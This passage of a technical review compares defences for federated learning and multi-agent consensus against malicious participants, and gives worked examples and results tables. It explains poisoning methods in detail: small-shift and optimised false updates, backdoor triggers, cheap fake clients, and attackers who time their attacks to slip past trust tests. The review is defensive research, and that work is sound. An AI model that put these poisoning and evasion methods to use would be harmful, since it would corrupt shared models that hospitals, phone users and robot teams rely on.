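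Jiang and colleagues defend their 90 per cent setting by claiming that more than 90 per cent of registered accounts on some mobile operating systems may be compromised. They cite work on detecting fake accounts in online social networks, which is weak evidence about devices that take part in training.

However, fake accounts weaken the argument based on the cost of breaking into devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a compromised client at $100 and a fake one at $1. Its experiments started with 3,400 honest clients and a server that limited the length of every update. Compromising 170 of the clients cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. Adding 1,458 fake clients instead, so that 30 per cent of all clients were malicious, cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17.0 points. Each fake client did less harm than a compromised one, but the attacker could afford many more.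 At $1 each, enough fake clients to outnumber all 3,400 honest ones would cost about $3,400, and enough to outnumber a billion Gboard installations would cost about a billion dollars.

Attackers can also gain a temporary or local majority while remaining a minority overall. If 40 per cent of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 6 per cent of rounds. If 10 per cent of the agents in a network of 100 are malicious and randomly placed, and each agent has five neighbours, the chance that at least one agent has mostly malicious neighbours is better than even. Attackers who can choose their positions can create such a local majority deliberately.

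An operator can make fake identities harder to create by requiring a verified phone number, a hardware key or a contract, and a robot can check for them by comparing radio fingerprints. If such checks work, a message-based rule may be the only other defence the system needs. But nobody can tell from the updates alone how many separate participants sent them, so the assumption of an honest majority depends on evidence from outside the messages.

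## Whether honest differences can be told from attacks

A message-based rule can ignore some honest nodes even when most nodes are honest, because it gives little or no weight to updates that lie far from the rest. A hospital that treats a rare disease, or a phone whose owner types in a minority language, sends such updates, and its data may be hard to replace. Attackers can hide false updates within the range of honest differences, and can also use those differences to make a rule discard honest nodes.

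### False updates inside the honest range

In the seven-update example, five honest nodes reported 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02, and two malicious nodes reported −10. Suppose both malicious nodes report 0.7 instead.

| Rule | Result with −10 | Result with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.13 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 5) | 1.02 | 0.80 |
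| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and the three reports of 0.7 are now one another's neighbours. Each scores 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the report of 0.9. The milder false value harms Krum and Multi-Krum more than the extreme one, and the plain average comes closest to the honest mean. No test on this round's values could identify the malicious nodes, because an honest node sent the same number.

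Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all its workers send

false value = μ + z·σ

The attacker picks z so that a few honest workers' values are likely to lie even further from the mean than the false value. Together with the malicious workers, these honest workers form a majority, which makes the false value the median. With 24 malicious workers out of 50, the attacker needs two such honest workers, and Baruch and colleagues calculate a z of 1.75 (about 1.4 if only the 26 honest workers are counted). If all workers draw their data from the same source, the attacker can estimate μ and σ from its own workers' data without seeing anyone else's.

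They tested this on small photographs with 51 workers, a fifth of them malicious, and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy. The attack cut that figure by 28 per cent with plain averaging, 45 per cent with a trimmed mean, 52 per cent with Bulyan and 66 per cent with Krum. Averaging did best because when a fifth of the workers shift by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. However, a single enormous vector would defeat averaging, and an attacker unsure of the server's rule could assign one worker to send it.

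Attackers can also plant a backdoor within the same range. With 24 per cent of workers malicious and a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations, models trained with the three robust rules misclassified 81 to 95 per cent of photographs marked with a small bright square, compared with 7 per cent under plain averaging.

In these tests, the honest workers' updates differed only because of random sampling, and momentum can average out much of that noise over many rounds. Momentum doesn't remove differences that come from the data themselves, because a worker with unusual data sends unusual updates every round.

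### Attacks fitted to a rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker looks for the false updates that push the combined model furthest against the direction it would otherwise have taken. Against Krum, the malicious workers send nearly identical vectors, so they count as one another's nearest neighbours. They avoid exact copies, which the server could easily spot.

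Against the trimmed mean and the median, attackers send values at or just beyond the edge of the honest range. The attack can work even if these values are trimmed. If 20 of 100 workers send values below all the honest ones, the trimmed mean discards those 20 along with the 20 highest honest values, and averages the 60 lowest honest values. The further apart the honest values are, the more this moves the result.

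Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and data spread unevenly among the workers. An attacker with full knowledge sees every worker's data and model, while one with partial knowledge sees only those of the malicious workers. The table gives the percentage of test examples that a neural network misclassified under no attack, partial knowledge and full knowledge, in that order.

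| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11, 75, 77 | 6, 14, 23 | 6, 28, 32 |
| Clothing | 16, 90, 91 | 10, 26, 28 | 9, 21, 29 |
| Tissue images | 29, 73, 81 | 17, 69, 69 | 17, 57, 63 |
| Breast cancer | 3, 17, 17 | 2, 14, 15 | 3, 17, 18 |

Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as much damage as those with full knowledge in most cases, so keeping honest updates secret gives little protection. Random false updates raised the error on the digits by at most one point. As the workers' data became more uneven, the errors of the trimmed mean and the median rose, with and without an attack. The researchers suggest that more varied honest models leave more room for false ones. Krum's error under attack started very high and fluctuated as the data became more uneven.

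This is consistent with the proofs for these rules, which bound how the error scales with the number of workers and examples, up to a constant. Fang and colleagues point out that the constant can greatly affect a real model.

### A limit for every rule

A better rule can only partly reduce this harm. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observe that a strange update may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from a node with rare data, in which case it is especially valuable, but the server can't tell which.

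Suppose 100 nodes train a model with one parameter x, and each node's error is ½(x − its target)². Ninety nodes have a target of 0 and ten report a target of 10. If the ten are malicious and only pretend to have that target, the best x is 0. If they are honest, the best x is the average of all 100 targets, which is 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, however long training lasts, so it ends with the same x, which is at least 0.5 from the best value in one of the two cases.

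The general version replaces the ten nodes with a share δ of all nodes and the target of 10 with b. The best value is then 0 or δb, so the squared error is at least (δb)²/4 in one of the cases. If everyone is honest, the average squared difference between a node's gradient and the mean gradient is G² = δ(1 − δ)b². Putting the two together gives

squared error ≥ δ·G² / (4(1 − δ))

In the example, δ is 0.1 and G² is 9, so the bound is 0.25, the square of 0.5. Doubling the share of possible attackers slightly more than doubles the bound, and doubling the typical distance between honest nodes quadruples it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit of the same order, δ·G², for every algorithm, including those that make random choices.

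The argument resembles the one about malicious majorities, but here the attackers are a minority and the conclusion is milder, since the unavoidable error disappears if the honest nodes agree.

It can also disappear if the honest nodes differ but a single model suits them all. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that honest gradients differ from their mean by at most B times the length of that mean. The differences then shrink to zero as the model approaches the optimum, and a false update becomes easier to notice. The assumption can hold when a model has so many parameters that it can fit every node's data at once. It can't hold in the 100-node example, because one parameter would have to be both 0 and 10.

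The proof requires B² to be below 1/(60·c·δ), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule and δ is the fraction of malicious nodes. If c is 1 and a tenth of the nodes are malicious, honest gradients can typically differ from their mean by only about 41 per cent of the mean's length. This is hard to satisfy when nodes have very different data, though Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large models usually meet the underlying assumption that one model can fit every node's data.

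### Bucketing

Many rules do much worse than the limit requires, because they choose a typical update when no node is typical. Bucketing addresses this by shuffling the updates, dividing them into groups of s, averaging each group, and giving the averages to a rule such as the median. In the earlier example, where honest nodes report +1 or −1 with equal probability, about half the averages are 0 when s is 2, so the median is usually 0 too. Because the server shuffles again every round, no honest node is consistently left out.

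Averaging updates in groups of s reduces the variance of the honest ones by a factor of s, but one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so the attackers' share can grow by the same factor. With 20 nodes, four of them malicious, and groups of two, up to four of the ten groups could be contaminated. With six malicious nodes, contaminated groups could form a majority.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on handwritten digits, sorted so that each worker held only a few classes. One test had 20 workers and no attackers, but some classes were much rarer than others. In the other, 5 of 25 workers were malicious and used an attack called mimic, in which they all copy the updates of one honest worker. Each copied update is plausible, but together the copies give that worker's data six times their proper weight. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

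| Rule | Rare classes, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without bucketing, models trained with the medians learned only the two or three most common classes, even though every worker was honest. Larger batches would not have helped, because a more accurate gradient from a worker with only two classes still reflects only those two. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping for practical use. It never discards an update and hardly needed bucketing.

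### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with deliberate ones. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule. Averaging over so many updates makes the inputs more alike, and there is no shuffle that could happen to spread the attackers across most of the groups. If the rule's robustness coefficient was κ, which bounds its squared error relative to the honest spread, the new coefficient is at most

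8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For a fixed κ and a small share of attackers, this shrinks in proportion to that share, as the lower limit does. With one malicious node among 100, the median's bound falls from 4.08 to 0.41. With ten, it rises slightly, from 5.06 to 5.39, so the theory does not guarantee an improvement in that case.

In the seven-update example with both false reports at 0.7, mixing moves Krum's output from 0.7 to 0.8, about a third of the way to the honest mean. The median becomes slightly less accurate because mixing lets the false reports influence the honest ones.

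The experiments are more favourable than the bound. Allouah and colleagues divided handwritten digits very unevenly among 17 workers, four of them malicious. They ran five attacks, including mimic, wrong labels and stronger versions of the attack by Baruch and colleagues. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent under the attack that harmed it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent.

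| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse in this comparison. With groups of two, 17 updates become nine, and four malicious workers can contaminate almost half of those. Mixing helped every rule, but the best accuracy was still 19 points below that of training without attackers. Part of that loss may be unavoidable with such uneven data, but the lower limit applies to gradients and doesn't measure the loss in accuracy.

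### Ignoring distant updates completely

Clipping is weak against numerous attackers because a distant update still pulls with the full clipping length τ, and many false updates pulling the same way add up to a large bias. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that this bias grows with both the attackers' share and the differences between honest nodes. In their example, ten honest clients scatter around (0, 0) and nine malicious ones cluster around (10, 10). The clipped estimate drifts towards the attackers even when the server starts it at the true honest mean.

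Their truncated-quadratic rule removes the pull of distant updates altogether. Starting from a reference point v, the server repeats

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), over the updates with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ

It sets τ from the median of the updates and their typical distance from that median. In the seven-update example with reports of −10, a start at 1 and τ = 0.5, the rule settles at 1.02. With τ = 0.35, it would also ignore the honest report of 1.4 and settle at 0.925. If the malicious nodes instead report 0.7, τ = 0.5 admits all seven updates and the result is their plain average, 0.93. The rule is very effective against false reports far from the honest updates, but it cannot recognise those close to them, and an honest node beyond the threshold loses all its influence.

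Wang and colleagues tested the rule with 20 clients, seven of them malicious. They sorted half of the training digits by class before distributing the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent under four of their six attacks. "Small shift" is the attack by Baruch and colleagues, and "long reversed mean" is the honest mean reversed and made several times longer. The row for clipping shows Huber aggregation, which Wang and colleagues prove is equivalent to clipping.

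| Rule | Small shift | Mimic | Reversed updates | Long reversed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 91.9 | 92.1 | 83.6 | 57.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.2 | 93.7 | 31.7 | 60.6 |
| Geometric median | 90.4 | 94.1 | 9.5 | 89.4 |
| Krum | 90.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 93.4 |
| Clipping | 94.3 | 96.0 | 9.8 | 81.5 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 91.5 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 96.5 |

Except on small photographs, the new rule is the only one whose accuracy never fell below 90 per cent. On those photographs, with 4 of 25 clients malicious, its lowest accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 53 for the next best rule. But its large advantage comes from the reversed attacks. Against small shifts and mimicry, where false updates look like honest ones, clipping did two to three points better. The new rule and clipping also have the same proven robustness coefficient.

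Wang and colleagues also tried mixing and bucketing with the older rules, with six malicious clients sending the long reversed mean. Bucketing failed because it can't guarantee protection once a quarter of the clients are malicious. Mixing helped when up to 60 per cent of the data were sorted by class but failed above 80 per cent, where an honest update's nearest neighbours often include false updates. The truncated-quadratic rule was the most accurate at every level of sorting, though it also lost accuracy as the data became more uneven.

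### Voting between models

Gong's *Secure Federated Learning* describes an ensemble defence that doesn't measure distances. The server trains many models, each with a small random selection of clients, and the models vote on every prediction. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses ten clients, about 82 per cent of the models involve no malicious client. When one answer has a large enough lead, the attackers can't overturn it, whatever they send. The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients, but it doesn't assume that honest clients have similar data.

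But this does little for unusual honest clients. If only one client holds a certain kind of data, it takes part in only about one model in a hundred, and the other models outvote that one. The limit on the attackers' influence also applies to an honest minority of the same size.

### A clean dataset as referee

Side information can separate the two cases in the 100-node example. If a tenth of the honest data are unusual, a clean dataset of 100 randomly chosen examples will almost certainly include some of them, and the server then knows that such data exist. The same dataset would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that holds only 1 per cent of the data.

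The server also has to use the clean data in a way that preserves this evidence. Fang and colleagues had the server reject the updates that most increased the error on a validation set. This stopped their attack on the trimmed mean in some cases but was not effective against their attack on Krum. Such a test may also remove an honest update that helps a rare group, because that update can increase the average validation error.

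FLTrust reduces the whole root dataset to one reference direction and ignores every update that points away from it. Suppose nine honest clients send (1, 0) and a tenth, with unusual data, sends (−0.6, 0.8). The honest average is (0.84, 0.08). If the server's root data give exactly that direction, the tenth client's update has a cosine of −0.52 with it and gets a trust score of zero. An attacker that sends the opposite update, (0.6, −0.8), gets a score of 0.52. Cao and colleagues tested biased root data, but this problem arises even when the root data are perfectly representative.

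Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a method, BR-DRAG, that turns updates towards the reference direction and keeps them all. For a client's update g and the server's reference r, the server computes

λ = c·(1 − cosine of g and r)

adjusted update = (1 − λ)·(‖r‖/‖g‖)·g + λ·r

and takes a plain average of the adjusted updates. The constant c was 0.5 in the experiments. An update that agrees with the reference keeps its direction, and the more it disagrees, the more the server replaces it with the reference. The next table applies both methods to the example, with a reference of length 1.

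| Update | Cosine | FLTrust's trust score | BR-DRAG's adjusted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), typical honest | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (−0.6, 0.8), unusual honest | −0.52 | 0 | (0.61, 0.26) |
| (0.6, −0.8), malicious | 0.52 | 0.52 | (0.69, −0.59) |

BR-DRAG preserves some of the unusual client's push on the second parameter, which FLTrust removes entirely, but it preserves more than twice as much of the attacker's. With nine typical clients, one unusual client and one attacker, the second parameter moves slightly in the wrong direction under both methods, though less under BR-DRAG. Comparing an update with a single reference direction shows only how far the update deviates from it, and an honest node may deviate further than an attacker.

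In the experiments, 40 workers held very uneven data, ten took part in each round, and the server had 3,000 root examples. In tests on small photographs where 30 per cent of the workers sent reversed updates, BR-DRAG's accuracy was higher than FLTrust's by 13.4 and 9.8 per cent at the two levels of unevenness tested. BR-DRAG also kept converging when 60 per cent of the workers were malicious. When Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from the root data, BR-DRAG's accuracy fell but was still higher than that of FLTrust with complete root data.

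The size of this gain is uncertain because the FLTrust baseline, as the paper defines it, replaces each client's direction with the server's, while the original method keeps the clients' directions. Xiao and colleagues also put FLTrust's trust scores into BR-DRAG and found that accuracy fell. But that version doesn't divide by the sum of the scores as FLTrust does, so every low score also shortens the model's step and slows training.

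Part of the gain may also come from the root data, since 3,000 examples are 30 times as many as FLTrust used in its main tests. With c = 0.5, BR-DRAG turns an update that points directly against the reference into a copy of the reference, so reversing an update can add to the server's influence. The comparison does not include a model trained on the root data alone, which would show how much the clients contributed.

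### Evidence that ignores the update

Physical evidence avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what an update contains. In the algorithm of Yemini and colleagues, an honest neighbour with very unusual data earns the same trust as one with typical data, and needs no more observations. The limit derived from the 100-node example therefore doesn't apply. The ten unusual nodes send the same messages whether they are honest or malicious, but their trust observations average above 0.5 if they are honest and below 0.5 if they are malicious.

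Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a network where a quarter of the agents have their optimum at b and the rest at 0. Trimming returns 0 in this network even when every agent is honest. With trust observations that meet the assumptions of Yemini and colleagues, the agents would converge to the true optimum, b/4.

The same indifference to content means that physical evidence can't catch a node whose signal looks legitimate but whose data someone has corrupted.

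## Whether side information can be obtained and trusted

A clean dataset or a radio measurement is useful only if someone can obtain it and it stays reliable under attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that privacy and regulation make a root dataset hard to build, because the server can't simply ask devices for samples. Ebron, Zhang and Yang, in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, also call clean root datasets impractical. They propose a message-based alternative, FedTruth, in which the server averages the updates, recomputes the average with more weight on the updates closest to it, and repeats this until the result settles. If the weights are inversely proportional to distance, which is one of the options they suggest, this is the standard procedure for computing a geometric median. FedTruth therefore needs an honest majority.

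The experiments also show that avoiding root data can reduce accuracy and slow convergence, as happened with FedTruth when clients' data were extremely uneven. FedTruth still did better than every other method tested except FLTrust, which had a root dataset.

Physical evidence requires antennas, cameras or tamper-resistant hardware, which someone has to buy and maintain. Interference can also make the observations less informative. If it halves the distance between the average observation and 0.5, the algorithm of Yemini and colleagues needs four times as many observations.

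### How much clean data, and how clean

According to *RFLPA* (2024), most organisations can obtain the root dataset that a defence like FLTrust needs, which may be as small as 200 examples. Clean data can be even easier to get for a company that trains a model itself before clients fine-tune it. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), such a company keeps back 100 images per class from its own training data, 1,000 in total, and uses them to run FLTrust. If every client's trust score is zero, the server applies its own update instead.

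Data kept back this way are clean but may not be representative. A company often fine-tunes with clients because their data differ from its own, and those differences would be missing from its root dataset.

Small amounts of contamination seem tolerable. Xiao and colleagues added noise to up to 10 per cent of a root dataset of 3,000 photographs. With 5 per cent (150 images) corrupted, their method, BR-DRAG, was about as accurate as their version of FLTrust was with clean data. But these errors were random, and an attacker who could choose the 150 images could probably do more harm.

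Imbalance can be more serious. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust collapsed under attack on several datasets when 60 per cent of the root examples came from one class. Root data can also become unbalanced after collection. A sample of last year's typing lacks this year's new words, so honest updates that teach the model those words may look suspicious. The FLTrust experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't measure the effect of stale root data.

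### Handing the check to an auditor

FL-OA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the root dataset with an outside organisation. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices and to the auditor.
2. The devices train on their own data, and the auditor trains on the root dataset in the same way.
3. The server forwards the devices' updates to the auditor, which compares each one with its own update and computes a trust score.
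4. The auditor returns the scores and the updates, rescaled to the length of its own. The server averages them, weighted by score.

The auditor computes the trust score as in FLTrust, but uses only the 30 per cent of each device's parameters with the highest importance scores. A parameter's importance score is the size of its change plus its relative deviation from the median change across devices. If a parameter changes by 0.03 and the median change is 0.01, its score is 0.03 + 0.02/0.01 = 2.03, so deviation counts for much more than size. A malicious majority of devices could control this median, but not the auditor's update.

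FL-OA also changes how devices train to make honest updates more alike. Each device first takes a small step in the direction that increases the error and measures the gradient again there, which steers training towards flatter regions of the error surface. A correction term then offsets the device's usual drift away from the shared model.

The main tests used 100 devices, with 20 taking part in each round. The table shows percentage accuracy on small photographs when malicious devices reversed the signs of half the parameters in their updates. The plain average also uses FL-OA's changes to local training, so the difference between its accuracy and FL-OA's comes from the audit.

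| Malicious devices | Plain average, even data | FL-OA, even data | Plain average, very uneven data | FL-OA, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 73.9 | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| 60% | 47.1 | 71.2 | 36.4 | 65.7 |
| 70% | 19.7 | 66.7 | 15.7 | 61.0 |

The audit clearly helps against a malicious majority, although accuracy still falls by almost 20 points when 70 per cent of devices are malicious.

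Comparisons with other defences are harder to interpret because FL-OA's training changes improve accuracy even without an attack, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each defence lost when half the devices were malicious. With photographs spread evenly across devices and random false updates, FL-OA lost 12.1 points and AlignIns, a message-based method, lost 12.0. In a harder test with 100 classes, removing both training changes lowered FL-OA's accuracy from 43.0 to 33.3 per cent. Auditing all the parameters instead of 30 per cent lowered it only to 41.6, so selecting parameters contributes much less than the training changes.

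In the same comparison, FLTrust's accuracy on evenly spread photographs fell from 81.5 to 49.9 per cent when half the devices sent random noise. This is surprising because FLTrust should have given the noise almost no weight. In a model with over ten million parameters, noise centred on zero is almost perpendicular to the server's update, with a typical cosine of about 0.0003. The comparison may therefore understate how well FLTrust works.

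The theory doesn't settle the matter either, because FL-OA's convergence proof has the same gap as FLTrust's: its error bound grows every round.

### What the auditor needs and whom it must satisfy

FL-OA removes the server's need for root data, but the auditor still has to obtain suitable data. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with auditor data that matched the devices' data poorly. Each device held photographs from only two of ten classes, and accuracy stayed below 60 per cent even without an attack. When 30 per cent of devices sent random noise, accuracy was about 26 per cent if the auditor also had only two classes, and 47 per cent if it had all ten. In the main tests with very uneven data, where devices' classes overlapped more, accuracy under the same attack was 73 per cent.

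The operator must also trust the auditor to be honest and secure. Zhang and colleagues expect the law and the auditor's concern for its reputation to keep it honest, but acknowledge that it could collude with malicious devices by raising their scores and lowering those of honest devices. They suggest averaging the scores of several independent auditors, but did not test this.

Averaging auditors' scores may be a weak safeguard. Suppose two honest auditors give an honest device 0.3 and a malicious one 0, while a corrupt third auditor gives them 0 and 1. The honest device then averages 0.2 and the malicious one 0.33. The median would give the right scores, 0.3 and 0, provided most auditors were honest.

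The auditor could also tamper with the updates it sends back. The server can prevent this by asking only for the scores and the length of the auditor's update, then rescaling its own copies. This would also reduce the traffic between them.

Auditing also creates a privacy risk, because another organisation sees every device's update. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from updates, and Zhang and colleagues leave protection against this to future work.

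### A root dataset for each region

If clients in different places have different data, a single root dataset may not represent any of them well. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides the clients into groups with similar data, such as phone users in the same state. Each group has its own local server, called a fog node, with a root dataset drawn to resemble that group's data. The fog node runs FLTrust on its own clients' updates, so clients in Alabama don't lose influence for typing differently from clients in Wisconsin. It then sends the result to a global server, which combines the results from all the groups.

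In the main tests, 100 clients formed ten groups of ten, and a fifth of all clients were malicious. The table gives percentage accuracy on small photographs. SCAFFOLD is a training method that corrects for differences between groups.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain average of groups | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Wrong labels | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
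| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaled backdoor | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

FoggyTrust did much better under the two attacks that optimise the direction of false updates. But FLTrust was far less accurate here than in its original experiments, which Rassou and Gonzalez say they could not reproduce. They suggest that differences in the model or in how the images were prepared may explain this.

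FoggyTrust also had ten times as much trusted data as FLTrust, because each of its ten fog nodes had 100 root examples and FLTrust had 100 in total. In tests without an attack, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.3 to 78.8 per cent when Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the fog nodes. A fairer comparison would give FLTrust 1,000 examples.

Wrong labels remained a weakness because they produce plausible updates that resemble one another. A group of ten clients also has fewer honest updates than a group of 100 to offset a mistaken trust score.

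Results were less favourable on real data, in a test using wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Karoo, Kruger and Serengeti, with ten clients in each region. The Trim attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8 to 43.0 per cent and FoggyTrust's from 64.6 to 60.3 per cent. Plain averaging was more accurate than either method, whether or not there were attackers. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that changes in weather, lighting and camera position make even one region's data too varied for reliable trust scores. They could run only 200 rounds of training, so a longer run might give a different ranking.

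The hierarchy requires trust in every fog node as well as the global server. If the global server takes a plain average, a single compromised fog node can move the model anywhere, just as one malicious client can in ordinary federated learning. Malicious clients have less influence here because their fog node rescales their updates and their group is only one of ten.

### Attacking only some of the time

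Physical evidence doesn't require clean data, but attackers can exploit the way agents accumulate it. The cumulative trust test accepts a neighbour whose observations average more than 0.5. Suppose an agent's observations average 0.45 when it attacks and 0.55 when it doesn't. If it attacks in 40 per cent of rounds, the overall average is

0.4·0.45 + 0.6·0.55 = 0.51

Its running total therefore tends to rise by 0.01 per round. With more observations, the honest agents become increasingly certain to trust the attacker. In this example, the attacker can pass with any attack rate below half.

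A faulty sensor that only sometimes reports wrong locations produces the same pattern. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.53 would catch this attacker, but an agent that attacked in 10 per cent of rounds would still average 0.54. The honest agents would have to know the attack rate in advance to choose the right threshold.

### Comparing neighbours with the most trusted one

Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbours. In every round, an agent finds the neighbour with the highest running total. It trusts that neighbour and all others whose totals are close enough to the highest, where the permitted gap after n rounds is

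a·nᵇ, with a > 0 and b between 0.5 and 1

Random differences between two honest neighbours' totals grow roughly in proportion to √n. The expected difference between an honest neighbour and an attacker grows in proportion to n, because the attacker falls a little further behind each round. The permitted gap therefore has to grow faster than √n but slower than n, so that it eventually includes all the honest neighbours and excludes all the attackers.

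The attacker in the example averages 0.51 per round and honest neighbours average 0.55, so the attacker's total falls behind theirs by an average of 0.04 per round. The next table uses a = 0.15 and b = 0.7, the values from the paper's simulations. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between two honest neighbours' totals, assuming honest observations are spread evenly over an interval 0.6 wide.

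| Rounds | Attacker's expected shortfall | Permitted gap | Typical honest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18.9 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 94.6 | 24.5 |

The agent would exclude this attacker after about 80 rounds on average. At that stage it would also often exclude honest neighbours, because the permitted gap is only about 1.5 times the typical honest difference.

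The proof assumes that all honest neighbours have the same average observation, that every malicious neighbour has a lower one, and that observations are independent with an unchanging distribution. It also assumes that the honest agents form a connected network. Under these conditions, every agent eventually judges all its neighbours correctly, and the honest agents reach agreement. However, false values accepted before the judgements become correct can permanently shift the agreed value, even beyond the range of the honest starting values, as in Yemini and colleagues' earlier work on averaging.

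The assumption of equal averages matters in practice. Suppose one honest neighbour has a clear line of sight and averages 0.65, while another is behind a wall and averages 0.60. The fixed threshold of 0.5 accepts both. With the comparison method, the second neighbour falls behind by 0.05 per round, so the agent eventually excludes it permanently.

Aydın and colleagues simulated 10 honest and 15 malicious agents whose values could range from −4 to 4. Observations of honest agents averaged 0.65. In one type of attack, malicious agents sent the most harmful permitted value every round, but their transmissions looked suspicious in either 20 or 80 per cent of rounds. At 20 per cent, observations of them averaged between 0.52 and 0.61, so the old test would have accepted all the malicious agents.

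The agents waited 60 rounds before they started averaging, and they reached agreement in all 100 trials of each set-up. When transmissions looked suspicious in only 20 per cent of rounds, attackers stayed undetected for longer and shifted the result further. When transmissions looked suspicious in 80 per cent of rounds, agents detected attackers quickly, and most of the remaining error came from excluding honest neighbours.

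The bounds are much weaker than these results. With the simulated settings, the bound on the probability of excluding an honest neighbour takes about 3.4 million rounds to fall below 1 per cent.

### Attackers who plan their timing

An attacker might instead stop for a while whenever it has attacked too often. Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, extend the method to malicious agents whose decisions depend on their own past attacks. Attackers may also coordinate, and their observations may average different values in different rounds. Honest agents still compare each neighbour with the most trusted one, but the permitted gap can be as small as

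√((1 + ε)·n·ln n)

for any fixed ε above 0. This grows only slightly faster than random honest differences, so the method can eventually catch attackers whose attacks become steadily rarer.

Malicious agents must still attack often enough for the guarantee to apply. If honest observations average E_H and observations during attacks average at most E_A, then with the smallest permitted gap the condition is

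(E_H − E_A) · (minimum expected number of attacks) ≥ 2·√((1 + ε)·n·ln n)

With averages of 0.7 and 0.3, meeting the condition within the first 200 rounds requires about 163 attacks. An agent that attacks in half the rounds meets it only after about 650 rounds. The attacker in the earlier example, with averages of 0.55 and 0.45 and an attack rate of 40 per cent, meets it after about 25,000 rounds.

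The guarantee covers attack rates that fall towards zero more slowly than 1/√n. An agent whose attacks become rarer than that may never stand out from the random noise. Each attack may do little harm, but the small shifts can add up.

Akgün and colleagues simulated 20 honest and 30 malicious agents over 200 rounds, with the averages of 0.7 and 0.3. The malicious agents attacked in every round, in half the rounds, or at one of two rates that changed over time. The honest agents identified the constant attackers after about 20 rounds, before averaging began at round 25. The other attackers avoided detection for longer and shifted the result more, but by round 200 few remained undetected and the honest agents had almost reached agreement.

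The simulations again did better than the theory requires. For this network, the theorem's limit on the shift in the agreed value is over 60 million, although no two permitted values are more than 8 apart.

In both studies, the agents agree on a number rather than train a model. Both used simulated trust observations, so neither tested an intermittent attacker against real radio measurements. The 2025 proof still assumes that honest observations are independent over time, and that observations of an attacker are independent given its decisions to attack.

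### The compromised insider

An attacker doesn't need a timing strategy if the attack leaves no physical trace. Suppose an attacker takes over the software of a robot on the team and makes it send false updates. The robot's signal is still genuine, so its trust observations average 0.55 like the rest of the team's, and further observations only make it look more trustworthy.

The algorithms for intermittent attackers don't solve this problem, because they assume that an attack lowers the average observation. An insider may even exploit the comparison between neighbours. If it is closer to the receiver and its observations average 0.75, it becomes the reference, and honest neighbours that average 0.55 fall behind by 0.2 per round. The agent would eventually exclude all of them and keep the insider.

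Checking an update against a root dataset can expose an insider because it tests the update itself, but it may miss a backdoor. Physical evidence and root data therefore fail against different attackers.

### What each defence costs

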